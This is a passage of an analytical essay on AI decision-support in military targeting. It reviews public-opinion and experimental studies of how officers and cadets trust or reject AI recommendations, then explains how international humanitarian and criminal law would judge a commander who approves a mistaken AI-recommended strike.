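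Large numbers of deaths may also affect whether people think the killing was intended. Allison and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans tended to think that high levels of civilian harm were deliberate. If a fast system killed many civilians by mistake, people could therefore believe that killing civilians was the policy.

### Naming an officer who would answer for the deaths

Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly answer for an autonomous weapon, and many members of the public have a similar worry. In the 2020 Ipsos survey, about 53% of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable. Rosendorf and colleagues reasoned that if this worry drove the opposition, telling people that military officers would be held responsible for civilian deaths should reduce that opposition. Some versions of their 2023 story included this information, but they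 found no evidence that it made people more willing to choose the autonomous drone.

One explanation is that participants had already assumed the commander would be accountable. The story has a commander who decides which drone to send, and participants in Kneer and Christen's study readily held a general responsible for what an AI pilot did. Another is that accountability comes too late to affect support for a weapon, since punishing an officer does nothing for those already killed. A third is that opponents who agreed with a pollster's statement about accountability had other reasons for their opposition.

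In polls, large majorities want a human to make the decision before a strike, but in this experiment a promise that a human would answer for it afterwards had little effect. The two kinds of study are too different to compare directly. Still, a government that hoped to reassure people about AI targeting would do better to explain what the commander checks than to stress that the commander is responsible.

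Naming a responsible officer could still affect whom people would blame if the drone killed civilians, but the experiment didn't ask.

### Which objections are likely to last

Opinions that depend on the current error rate should change as the technology improves, but others may not. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of an attitude towards autonomous weapons depends on whether people hold it as a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent character or the outcomes of using it. These two distinctions give four kinds of reasoning, shown here with invented examples.

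| | About the weapon itself | About outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Held as a moral conviction | "A machine must never decide to kill a person." | "It is wrong to use any weapon that kills more civilians than necessary." |
| Not held as a moral conviction | "I would rather have a human pilot." | "The software isn't accurate enough yet." |

The objection in the top left should be the hardest to change, because better accuracy doesn't address it. The one in the bottom right should disappear if the software improves. The one in the top right is mixed, because people may hold the conviction firmly while judging a particular weapon by how many civilians it kills.

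Horowitz and Maxey checked this scheme with two surveys of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different kinds of reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This helps explain why large majorities can reject autonomous weapons in a poll while many people in an experiment switch to one that makes fewer mistakes. A poll counts all opponents together, but only some of them would still object no matter how accurate the weapons were.

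*Algorithmic Aversion?* included a follow-up survey on one of the more stable objections, that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. The survey found only limited evidence that people with this concern were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, so the concern may decide few people's opinions even if it is sincere.

When a commander has to approve every strike, the objection that a machine must never decide to kill no longer applies, at least on paper. Most of the remaining objections to decision-support software concern outcomes, so public support should depend heavily on the software's record and could fall quickly after a strike like the one on Minab. The objection to machines deciding, which doesn't depend on outcomes, could also return if people learned that officers spent 20 seconds on each name, because many might conclude that the machine had made the decision.

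## Studies of military personnel who act on AI recommendations

Many citizens accept AI-assisted strikes on the assumption that an officer checks the software's work. How trained people actually treat such advice also matters for judging a particular commander. A commander who missed a problem with the missile building that most officers would have noticed fell short of an ordinary professional standard. If most would have missed it too, more of the fault probably lies with the software, the training or the pace of work, although common practice can itself be careless.

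### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice. For example, a commander approves the strike on the missile building because the software lists it, even though footage on the next screen shows a family. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert.

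Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is as good as a human's or better. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Both definitions depend on how good the advice is. An officer may be sensible to approve nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right, or to hesitate over one that is wrong 10% of the time. Counting approvals is therefore not enough to identify either error.

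Legal and ethical writers worry mostly about automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises them for repeating this worry without evidence from military targeting and for overlooking research in which people became reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest test is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes. Some received intelligence from the system, and others received it from human intelligence officers.

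Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from humans. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

In their project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler suggested that people might either defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability. The finding points to a preference for human intelligence, but the reason for it remains unclear. Officers would hesitate most when many civilians are nearby whether they doubted the software's accuracy or expected more blame for trusting a machine.

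Comparing two sources also shows only which one people trust more. Suppose participants approved 70% of the strikes that analysts recommended and 60% of those that the software recommended, when only half the targets in each set were genuine. They would appear averse to algorithms while still approving too many of the software's targets. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that soldiers give a machine's advice special authority, but weaker evidence about how many bad recommendations they approve.

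Shereshevsky reports that explaining the advice in more detail eliminated the gap between the two groups. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes only a reduction in aversion, along with more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. A reader commenting on Schneier's post adds that the second experiment supplied three pieces of source data with each strike. If only the second experiment did so, the evidence that explanations help comes from comparing two experiments whose participants may have differed in other ways.

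More approvals don't necessarily mean that officers are making better decisions. Three reasons listed beside a name could help an officer catch a mistake, or could make the mistake look well founded. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

The same reader reports from the paper's tables that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Two officers with the same file may therefore reach different decisions for reasons unrelated to the file or the software, so asking what a normal officer would have done is likely to produce a range of answers.

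### Cadets who identified aircraft

Kahn and colleagues could measure resistance to bad advice more directly, because they knew which recommendations were wrong. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice wrong about half the time.

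In May 2025, 236 of the 529 West Point cadets invited to take part completed the study. The researchers drew the 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey in nine countries, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for skill and background, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

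Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and so had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after an adjustment that included practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

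Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% of the time when the adviser was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). This is roughly what an army would want from its officers, provided that the information it gives them about testing is accurate.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 rounds. The published total of 516 therefore seems to include nearly every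 easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as averse to algorithms.

The cadets resisted bad advice fairly well, but these numbers don't show how often they wrongly rejected good advice. Unlike the Israeli personnel, they did not trust the AI less than the analyst. The difference in task may explain this. The cadets were identifying aircraft in an exercise, where a mistake kills nobody, while the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the AI when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage.

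### What senior officers want from a system

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and many had decades of service, whereas cadets have not yet commanded troops in a war. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5.

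This was a conjoint experiment, like the one by Allison and colleagues on public support. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied at random in nine features. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives some of the features' effects on trust.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
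| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, equivalent to about 1.2 points on the original scale. Officers trusted the technology less once it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. Some said they compared civilian deaths with the number of American soldiers saved. Lushenko contrasts these results with earlier work by Verdiesen on military views of autonomous weapons and rejects the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

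Officers also trusted a system more when a human and the AI shared control than when a human operated it manually. They seem to want both the software's help and the power to overrule it, which is roughly what a commander has with Maven.

The survey measured "trust", but the descriptions also listed how many people had died. Respondents trusted an equally precise system less when more civilians were killed, so they were partly judging the outcome. Officers might likewise think worse of a colleague's decision because it turned out badly. But rating a technology differs from rating a person, which the survey didn't cover.

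### Advice about whose lives to risk

An AI system can influence an officer's moral priorities as well as beliefs about the target. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre for three months. Forty-one cadets had a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 had a human. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

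Afterwards the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they could save all the civilians, save all the soldiers, or choose one of three compromises. Saving every soldier led to the fewest deaths, about 4 million instead of 6 million, but meant sacrificing the civilians. After the cadets chose, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. These included 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, so the two were almost equally persuasive. With groups this small, though, a true difference of 25 percentage points would be easy to miss.

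The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 of them returned to their original answer. Many of these cadets evidently had no settled view of how many soldiers a civilian's life was worth, or were willing to revise it twice in one exercise. If experienced officers are similar, their decisions may depend on which consideration they heard last from the software or their staff. One approval would then be weaker evidence of a commander's character.

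### How responsible the decision-maker feels

Commanders who feel that the software made the decision may take less care over it, a worry that Dobos and colleagues discuss in an article for the Australian Army Research Centre. Pessimists argue that soldiers have less reason to prevent mistakes they can blame on their technology. Soldiers who leave moral decisions to software may also lose the skill of making them over time, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. After a pilot study, the Australian team designed a choice experiment to measure how AI support affects battlefield decisions, followed by open-ended questions for participants.

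In the pilot study *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators watching a radar grid. An enemy left alone would kill five allied soldiers. Attacking would kill the enemy but had a 10% to 50% chance of also killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. With 20 allies at a 30% risk, for example, an attack would kill six allies on average, so holding fire would be slightly better.

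The cadets did the task with basic visual help (level 0), then with a scale that showed the risk to allies (level 1), and also with a system that recommended whether to attack (level 2). After each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The cadets felt less responsible with the recommendation even though they could always refuse it and so had as much formal power as before.

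The drop did not lead to visibly worse decisions. Cadets attacked about as often with the recommendation as without it, and they picked the option with the fewest expected deaths at least as often. But the system always recommended that option, except in one kind of case where the two choices were equal. A cadet who followed every recommendation without thinking would have scored almost perfectly, so the pilot study couldn't detect carelessness.

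A later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), dealt with this problem by giving the AI a bias. Cadets played some rounds with an aggressive AI, some with a conservative one and some with none. The advice influenced their decisions when allies were at risk, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI, which is a more worrying combination.

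Both experiments also tried to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own actions, without asking about it. People tend to perceive a shorter gap between an action and its result when they act intentionally, so the researchers played a tone after each decision and asked cadets to estimate the delay. In the pilot study, AI support lowered the cadets' stated responsibility but had no effect on this measure. Cadets in the pilot also showed a weaker sense of agency in the difficult moral cases, while those in the later experiment showed a stronger one. Because these results conflict, it would be unwise to conclude much about commanders from this measure.

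In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, people felt about as responsible when they commanded a robot as when they commanded a human. People may therefore feel responsible for an order they give to a machine, but less responsible for a decision that a machine recommended to them. If so, a commander who authorises a strike on an AI system's recommendation would feel less responsible for it.

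How much choice the software leaves also matters. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people, who were not soldiers, supervise a delivery drone on video. When the drone got into trouble, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The researchers made the last flight end in a crash whatever the participant chose.

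People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action also thought they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. They judged themselves much as the path model predicts people will judge others.

A commander who can only approve or refuse a strike still has a real choice, because refusing may save the people in the building. Participants with one action could likewise only accept or reject it, but rejecting it left the drone in trouble, and they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit their finding by offering pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible without giving them any useful control. A list of 40 targets would be a pseudo-choice if the commander had no evidence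 to tell good targets from bad ones.

Feeling less responsible is also not an excuse in itself. Like the nurse in the hospital experiment, an officer could sincerely feel like a minor part of the process and still be the person the public holds responsible.

### Combat pressure and long queues

None of the participants in these studies were at war. They knew that no one would die and that researchers would look at their answers, which may have made them more careful. One reader of *Black Box Warfare* raised this objection after noticing that the paper mentions the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, which give little sign of aversion to the software.

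Danger might make officers accept a machine's answer uncritically, or it might make them more likely to reject it, as the Vincennes crew did with their system's output under stress. Lushenko cites research by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. He acknowledges that the war college survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

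A long queue of targets is a more serious problem for the optimistic findings. Experiments outside the military have found that people miss more of a system's failures when it is usually reliable. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong will naturally check the next one less closely. The West Point study could not produce this effect because it had only ten rounds, half the advice was wrong, and participants got no feedback after the practice.

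The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A commander who opens Maven's list sees the recommendation first and may have no view of their own to defend. Requiring officers to assess the evidence before seeing the software's recommendation would bring their work closer to the experiment, but it would remove much of the speed that armies buy the software for.

Commanders sometimes don't know that advice came from a machine. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how analysts or software had produced the information. Even an officer who is averse to algorithms has no reason to discount advice without knowing that it came from one. Any bias would operate earlier, among the analysts who turned the software's output into a report.

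The quick reviews in Gaza are therefore compatible with the aversion in the Israeli experiments. Officers may distrust the software individually and still approve its targets quickly because they have orders to do so. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish individual automation bias from organisational error, which occurs when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

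### How officers might judge a colleague

These studies measured officers' decisions, their trust in technology and their feelings about their own responsibility. None asked officers to judge another officer who had approved or refused a strike, so inferring blame from them is risky. An officer who would have hesitated might condemn a colleague who didn't, or might sympathise because they know what it is like to face a queue of targets.

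The closest evidence on how professionals judge their peers comes from medicine. Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed German physicians, who judged a doctor more leniently than the American public did. Officers may be similarly lenient with one another, though differences between Germany and the United States could explain part of the physicians' leniency.

Lushenko also found that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it more, although the evidence was weak. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If officers think so too, they may blame a colleague less for relying on an officially approved system than for relying on software a unit had adopted by itself, even if the colleague made the same check and killed the same people in both cases.

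## How military law judges the authorising commander

A military lawyer has to work through four questions, usually in this order: whether the target was lawful, whether the commander did everything feasible to verify it, whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, and what the commander knew or intended. The first three determine whether the strike broke the law of war (international humanitarian law). The fourth determines whether the commander committed a crime, and a strike can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime.

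Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and Iran aren't parties either. All three are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding. The United States accepts that customary law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions and avoid excessive harm, though it disputes some details.

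### Whether the target was lawful

Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The building met this test while it held missiles. Once the enemy had moved them out and a family had moved in, it was a civilian home and no longer met the test, unless the enemy planned to use it again.

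The law of war leaves room for mistakes, so a mistaken strike doesn't prove that the commander broke the law. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, quote the lawyer Marko Milanovic's view that killing a civilian by mistake is not in itself a violation if the attacker respected all the relevant principles.

Recommendations about people also raise the question of who may lawfully be attacked. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. States also attack members of armed groups, although they disagree about who counts as a member. Lavender's score reflects closeness to such a group as well as membership, but closeness is not a legal ground for attack. A militant's brother or landlord may share many of the militant's contacts and visit the same addresses, so the score could correctly identify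 an association and still put a protected person on the list.

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat someone as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. States have never agreed how much doubt is enough. Some doubt always remains, so a literal reading would rule out nearly every attack. Britain declared when it ratified the protocol that only substantial doubt counts. A system like Lavender makes the vagueness harder to avoid, because somebody has to choose a threshold score and no treaty specifies one.

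Since a revision in July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has told commanders to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates a military objective. The manual previously denied that customary law required this presumption in cases of doubt, and Talbert and Wolfendale cite a 2021 complaint that the US military acknowledged only a duty to take feasible precautions in good faith. An American commander could cite a recommendation from Maven as information that rebuts the presumption, but how far it helps depends on what the commander did to check it.

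### What the commander had to check

Article 57 requires people who plan an attack or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The duty therefore falls on the authorising commander personally as well as on the staff. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. New footage of the missile building was feasible if a drone could have filmed it within an hour and the strike could have waited, but it may not have been if the enemy was about to launch.

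*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), opens with the ICRC's own view of how the law applies to decision-support software. Commanders may use such software, and it may help them meet their duty to assess information from all available sources. But a human has to decide whether a person or object is a lawful target, and relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law. In one of the ICRC's examples, a system gives 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends striking it with artillery. The 85% applies only to what the vehicle is, so a commander would still have to find out whether the crew is surrendering or whether a bus full of civilians is parked alongside.

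In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says the test for an investigator is whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on any AI system behind it. Corn adds that the commander, or the commander's advisers, must know where the information came from. Senior Israeli leaders who received reports that didn't mention software would have had trouble meeting that requirement, though the failure seems to lie mainly with whoever designed the reports.

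The law is less clear when an army creates its own time pressure. A commander with 20 seconds per target can truthfully say that an hour's check was impossible. But Article 57 also applies to the people who plan attacks, including the superior who set that pace. If the only reason for haste was that headquarters wanted to strike more targets that week, a longer check was probably feasible for the army, even if it wasn't for the commander. The ICRC asks armies to preserve enough time for deliberation and notes that US Army guidance recommends "tactical patience" to reduce civilian casualties.

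The duty continues after approval. If the pilot reports children in the yard, anyone with the power to cancel or suspend the attack must do so once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

### Whether the expected harm was excessive

A lawful target may still be illegal to attack because of the civilians nearby. The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the actual death toll matters only as evidence of what the commander should have expected.

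If the missiles are still in the building and could kill forty people in a town, most lawyers would probably accept a strike that the staff expect to kill four civilians. If the building held only one radio, most would probably reject the same strike. For cases in between, there is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

In the original story, the missiles are gone and the staff expect no civilian deaths. The strike passes the proportionality test on paper because the forecasts of both military advantage and civilian harm are wrong. Any fault lies in the verification of the target. This will often be true of AI errors, since estimates of civilian harm normally assume that the target is what the staff think it is.

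Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider changing the test for strikes assisted by decision-support systems. One option is to presume a strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either would give a reviewing lawyer a firmer rule to apply, but the second would require states to agree on what makes a target valuable. Shereshevsky also warns that an enemy could exploit the limit by placing more of its fighters among civilians.

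### The reasonable commander

Lawyers ask what a competent commander would have decided with the information available at the time, because the danger looks obvious once a family has died. Two war crimes trials did much to shape this test.

In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his retreating troops to destroy buildings across Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, and force the inhabitants out. He expected a Soviet army to follow and wanted to deny it shelter, but the Soviets did not follow far. An American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted in 1948 that the destruction could look unnecessary in retrospect. It convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him over the destruction, because he could honestly have concluded at the time that military necessity required it.

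Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo and subjected its civilians to shelling and sniper fire. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2003 and increased his sentence to life imprisonment on appeal. The trial judges said the test for proportionality is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

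Rendulic's judges concentrated on whether he was honest. Galić's judges added a standard of care, which is harder for a commander who uses Maven to meet. An officer who never opened the folder on the missile building may honestly have believed that the missiles were there, but leaving an available folder unopened was hardly a reasonable use of information. Neither test helps the family's relatives if the folder contained nothing to raise suspicion.

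The standard assumes that reasonable commanders would mostly agree. Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested this by asking experts, including military officers and academics who specialise in the law and ethics of war, to make proportionality decisions about hypothetical attacks. The experts differed widely about how much civilian harm was acceptable, despite having the same facts and applying the same principle.

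These were hypothetical cases without AI, and experts may agree more about extreme cases than about the less extreme ones that suit an experiment. But the result still makes prosecution harder, because if respected experts would accept very different numbers of deaths for the same target, a defence lawyer can nearly always find one who would have approved the strike. The duty to verify is easier to enforce, because a court can more easily establish whether a drone was available than how many deaths an attack on a headquarters would justify.

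### What the commander knew or intended

A state is responsible when its forces break the law of war. A court can convict the commander of a war crime only if prosecutors also prove a guilty state of mind. The best-known modern rules are in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but Palestine has. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza on that basis.

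Two of the war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute could apply to an unlawful strike. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage. The word "clearly" makes this threshold higher than the one in Additional Protocol I, so a commander can approve a strike that is disproportionate under the Protocol without committing this crime.

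Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines the mental element that applies unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges held in 2009 that recklessness, which is consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough under this article. The judges in Galić, applying the law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, had held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as a wilful one. A commander who suspected that the missile building held a family, and ordered the strike without checking, might be guilty under the older approach but not under the ICC's.

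Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it removes the mental element of the crime. For these crimes, an honest mistake usually does. A commander who believed that the building held missiles was not directing an attack against civilians. The article doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, but claiming an absurd one may not help much in practice, because judges can infer that the defendant didn't believe it.

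NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a precedent for a strike based on bad information from a database. American intelligence officials had mistaken the embassy for the intended target, and their databases failed to reveal the error. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor thought it would be wrong to hold the aircrew responsible. It also advised against trying to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information. A commander whose wrong information came from software would make the same argument, though it would be weaker if the commander knew how often the software was wrong.

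National military law can punish less serious faults than international criminal law can. The American military code punishes dereliction of duty through neglect and killing through culpable negligence, which is worse than ordinary carelessness. A commander whom no international court would convict could therefore face a court-martial at home, or lose command without a trial.

### Ordering a strike and failing to control subordinates

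In international criminal law, "command responsibility" makes superiors liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, so it is usually the wrong charge against a commander who personally authorised a strike. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or report them. The United States convicted General Yamashita on an early version of this idea.

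Ordering a strike is a personal act, and a court judges the officer on that order. In the Galić case, the judges found that he had ordered the crimes around Sarajevo, so they did not need to rely on his failure to control his troops.

A commander can be convicted for what they "should have known" only when a subordinate has committed a crime, so this standard can't be used against a commander who was merely careless in authorising a strike. Maven and Lavender are not subordinates in this sense and can't commit crimes, and the analyst who confirmed the missile building in good faith committed none. A general can therefore be guilty because of what they should have known about their soldiers' murders, but if they personally order a strike on the wrong house, they are guilty at the ICC only if they acted with intent and knowledge.

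The same limit protects the superior who allowed 20 seconds per target. If the authorising commander made an honest mistake and committed no crime, there is no subordinate's crime for which the superior could be held responsible. Criminal law can therefore produce something like Sparrow's responsibility gap even though a human approved every strike. Command responsibility would apply if, for example, an analyst deliberately put civilians on the list and the commander ignored signs of it.

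### What a known error rate proves

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are correct. Reviewers catch five of the ten errors and reject none of the correct recommendations. The commander approves the other 95, of which five are wrong, so any one approved target has about a 5.3% chance of being wrong. If each wrong strike kills a family of four, those five strikes kill 20 people who were in no estimate of civilian harm.

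A finding of negligence requires the commander to have taken less care than a reasonable officer would. The 5.3% error rate can't establish this without knowing what reducing it would have required. Say a second check takes ten minutes per target and would catch four of the five remaining errors. Checking all 95 targets would take about 16 hours of staff time and save 16 people. If the targets are buildings and nothing urgent depends on them, a reasonable commander would have little reason to skip the check. If missiles are already landing on a town, the commander may have to strike without it. An officer who never asked what the error rate was could be negligent for that reason alone.

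Recklessness requires the commander to have been aware of the risk, and knowing the system's error rate is good evidence of awareness. A commander who has never seen the error rate therefore has a better defence than one who asked for it, which is a bad incentive. Some legal systems limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The risk must also be unjustified. Accepting a 5% chance of hitting the wrong building might be justified to stop a launch, but would be much harder to justify for killing a junior militant at home.

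Intent is the hardest to prove, but a prosecutor could argue that a commander who knows the error rate also knows that civilian deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. By the time the commander has approved 13 of these targets, it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong, and by the end of the batch it is certain.

The defence would reply that the court has to consider each attack separately. The commander thought each of the 95 targets was very probably lawful and never directed an attack against someone known to be a civilian. The defence probably has the better argument at this error rate. It would not if 60 of the 95 targets were wrong, because nobody who knew that could claim to believe each target was lawful.

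The rate also can't show whether a particular strike was careless, because it averages over targets with different evidence. Suppose 60 of the approved targets had fresh drone footage and one of these was wrong, a rate of 1.7%. The other 35 rested on old phone data, and four were wrong, a rate of 11.4%. A commander who approved one of the 35 took a much larger risk of error than the overall rate. And if the footage of one of the 60 showed washing on the line and a pram by the door, the low rate for that group doesn't excuse a commander who missed them.

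A death doesn't prove carelessness either, since even a careful process will make some mistakes. The true error rate is also hard to find out. The figure in the manual may come from tests done elsewhere, and the ICRC warns that enemies who change their behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete. In war, an army often learns that a target was wrong only if somebody investigates the strike.

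### Disagreement about where fault lies

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) blames the Pentagon's target-selection process, rather than one person or program, for the American strikes in Kunduz, Kabul and Minab. A review of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so the Pentagon knew what it needed to fix. In 2022 it began to do so with a plan to reduce civilian harm and about 166 new staff, but under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts.

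Crootof accepts that only people who act wilfully should be criminally liable for war crimes. But this leaves accidents with no legal remedy, and an army that pays nothing for them has little reason to prevent them. Crootof proposes compensating the victims and creating ways to hold institutions to account without having to convict anyone. This fits the missile building case well if the fault lay in an old database or a 20-second limit, but less well if the commander had an hour and a relevant folder and did not open the folder or talk to the analyst.

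Talbert and Wolfendale are less willing to excuse individuals. They object to the phrase "honest mistake", which the Pentagon used after the Kabul strike, because a person may fail to foresee harm through caring too little about the people it would happen to, and can then be blamed for that failure. But they also think that examining individuals one at a time can leave no one responsible, because each person involved in a strike knows only some of the facts. They cite the political scientist Neta Crawford's finding that civilian deaths rose and fell as the Americans changed their rules of engagement and procedures. If she is right, the people who wrote those rules had considerable control over deaths that their spokesmen called unavoidable.

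Filler thinks that AI can make commanders more accountable. Human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and software can record what information the commander saw and which options they rejected. Filler distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which needs a person who must answer for the decision. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without question ethically the same as ordering an attack based on an unverified report. Filler's model is the navy captain who loses her command after a collision that happened while she was asleep. This standard is strict, but it doesn't make the captain a criminal.

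The USS Vincennes case shows how useful a record can be. Crootof, unlike Kahn and colleagues, says the ship's system mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter, and attributes the disaster mainly to automation bias. The two accounts would assign fault quite differently. The navy's investigators at least had the ship's data tapes, which showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew had reported it descending. Without the tapes, the investigators would have had to rely solely on what frightened people remembered.

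Others expect fault to become harder to prove. The ICRC warns that how these systems work, and how people interact with them, may make it difficult to enforce individual criminal responsibility. One reason is that a complex system can merge several analyses into a single output, leaving the user with only one real decision, whether to trust it. Another is that some systems keep updating during use, so an investigator who runs the missile building through the software a month later may get a different answer from the one the commander saw.

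Both sides can be right, because the charges require different evidence. A log showing that the commander spent 20 seconds on the building and never opened the folder is strong evidence of negligence but much weaker evidence of intent, since it doesn't record what the commander believed. Better records should therefore make it easier to discipline careless officers while leaving war crimes convictions about as rare as they are now. They won't make discipline easier if the army keeps the logs secret or doesn't look at them.

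### Rules that name the human as responsible

Governments have answered worries about military AI largely by repeating that humans remain responsible. Several of their rules cover autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends a target.

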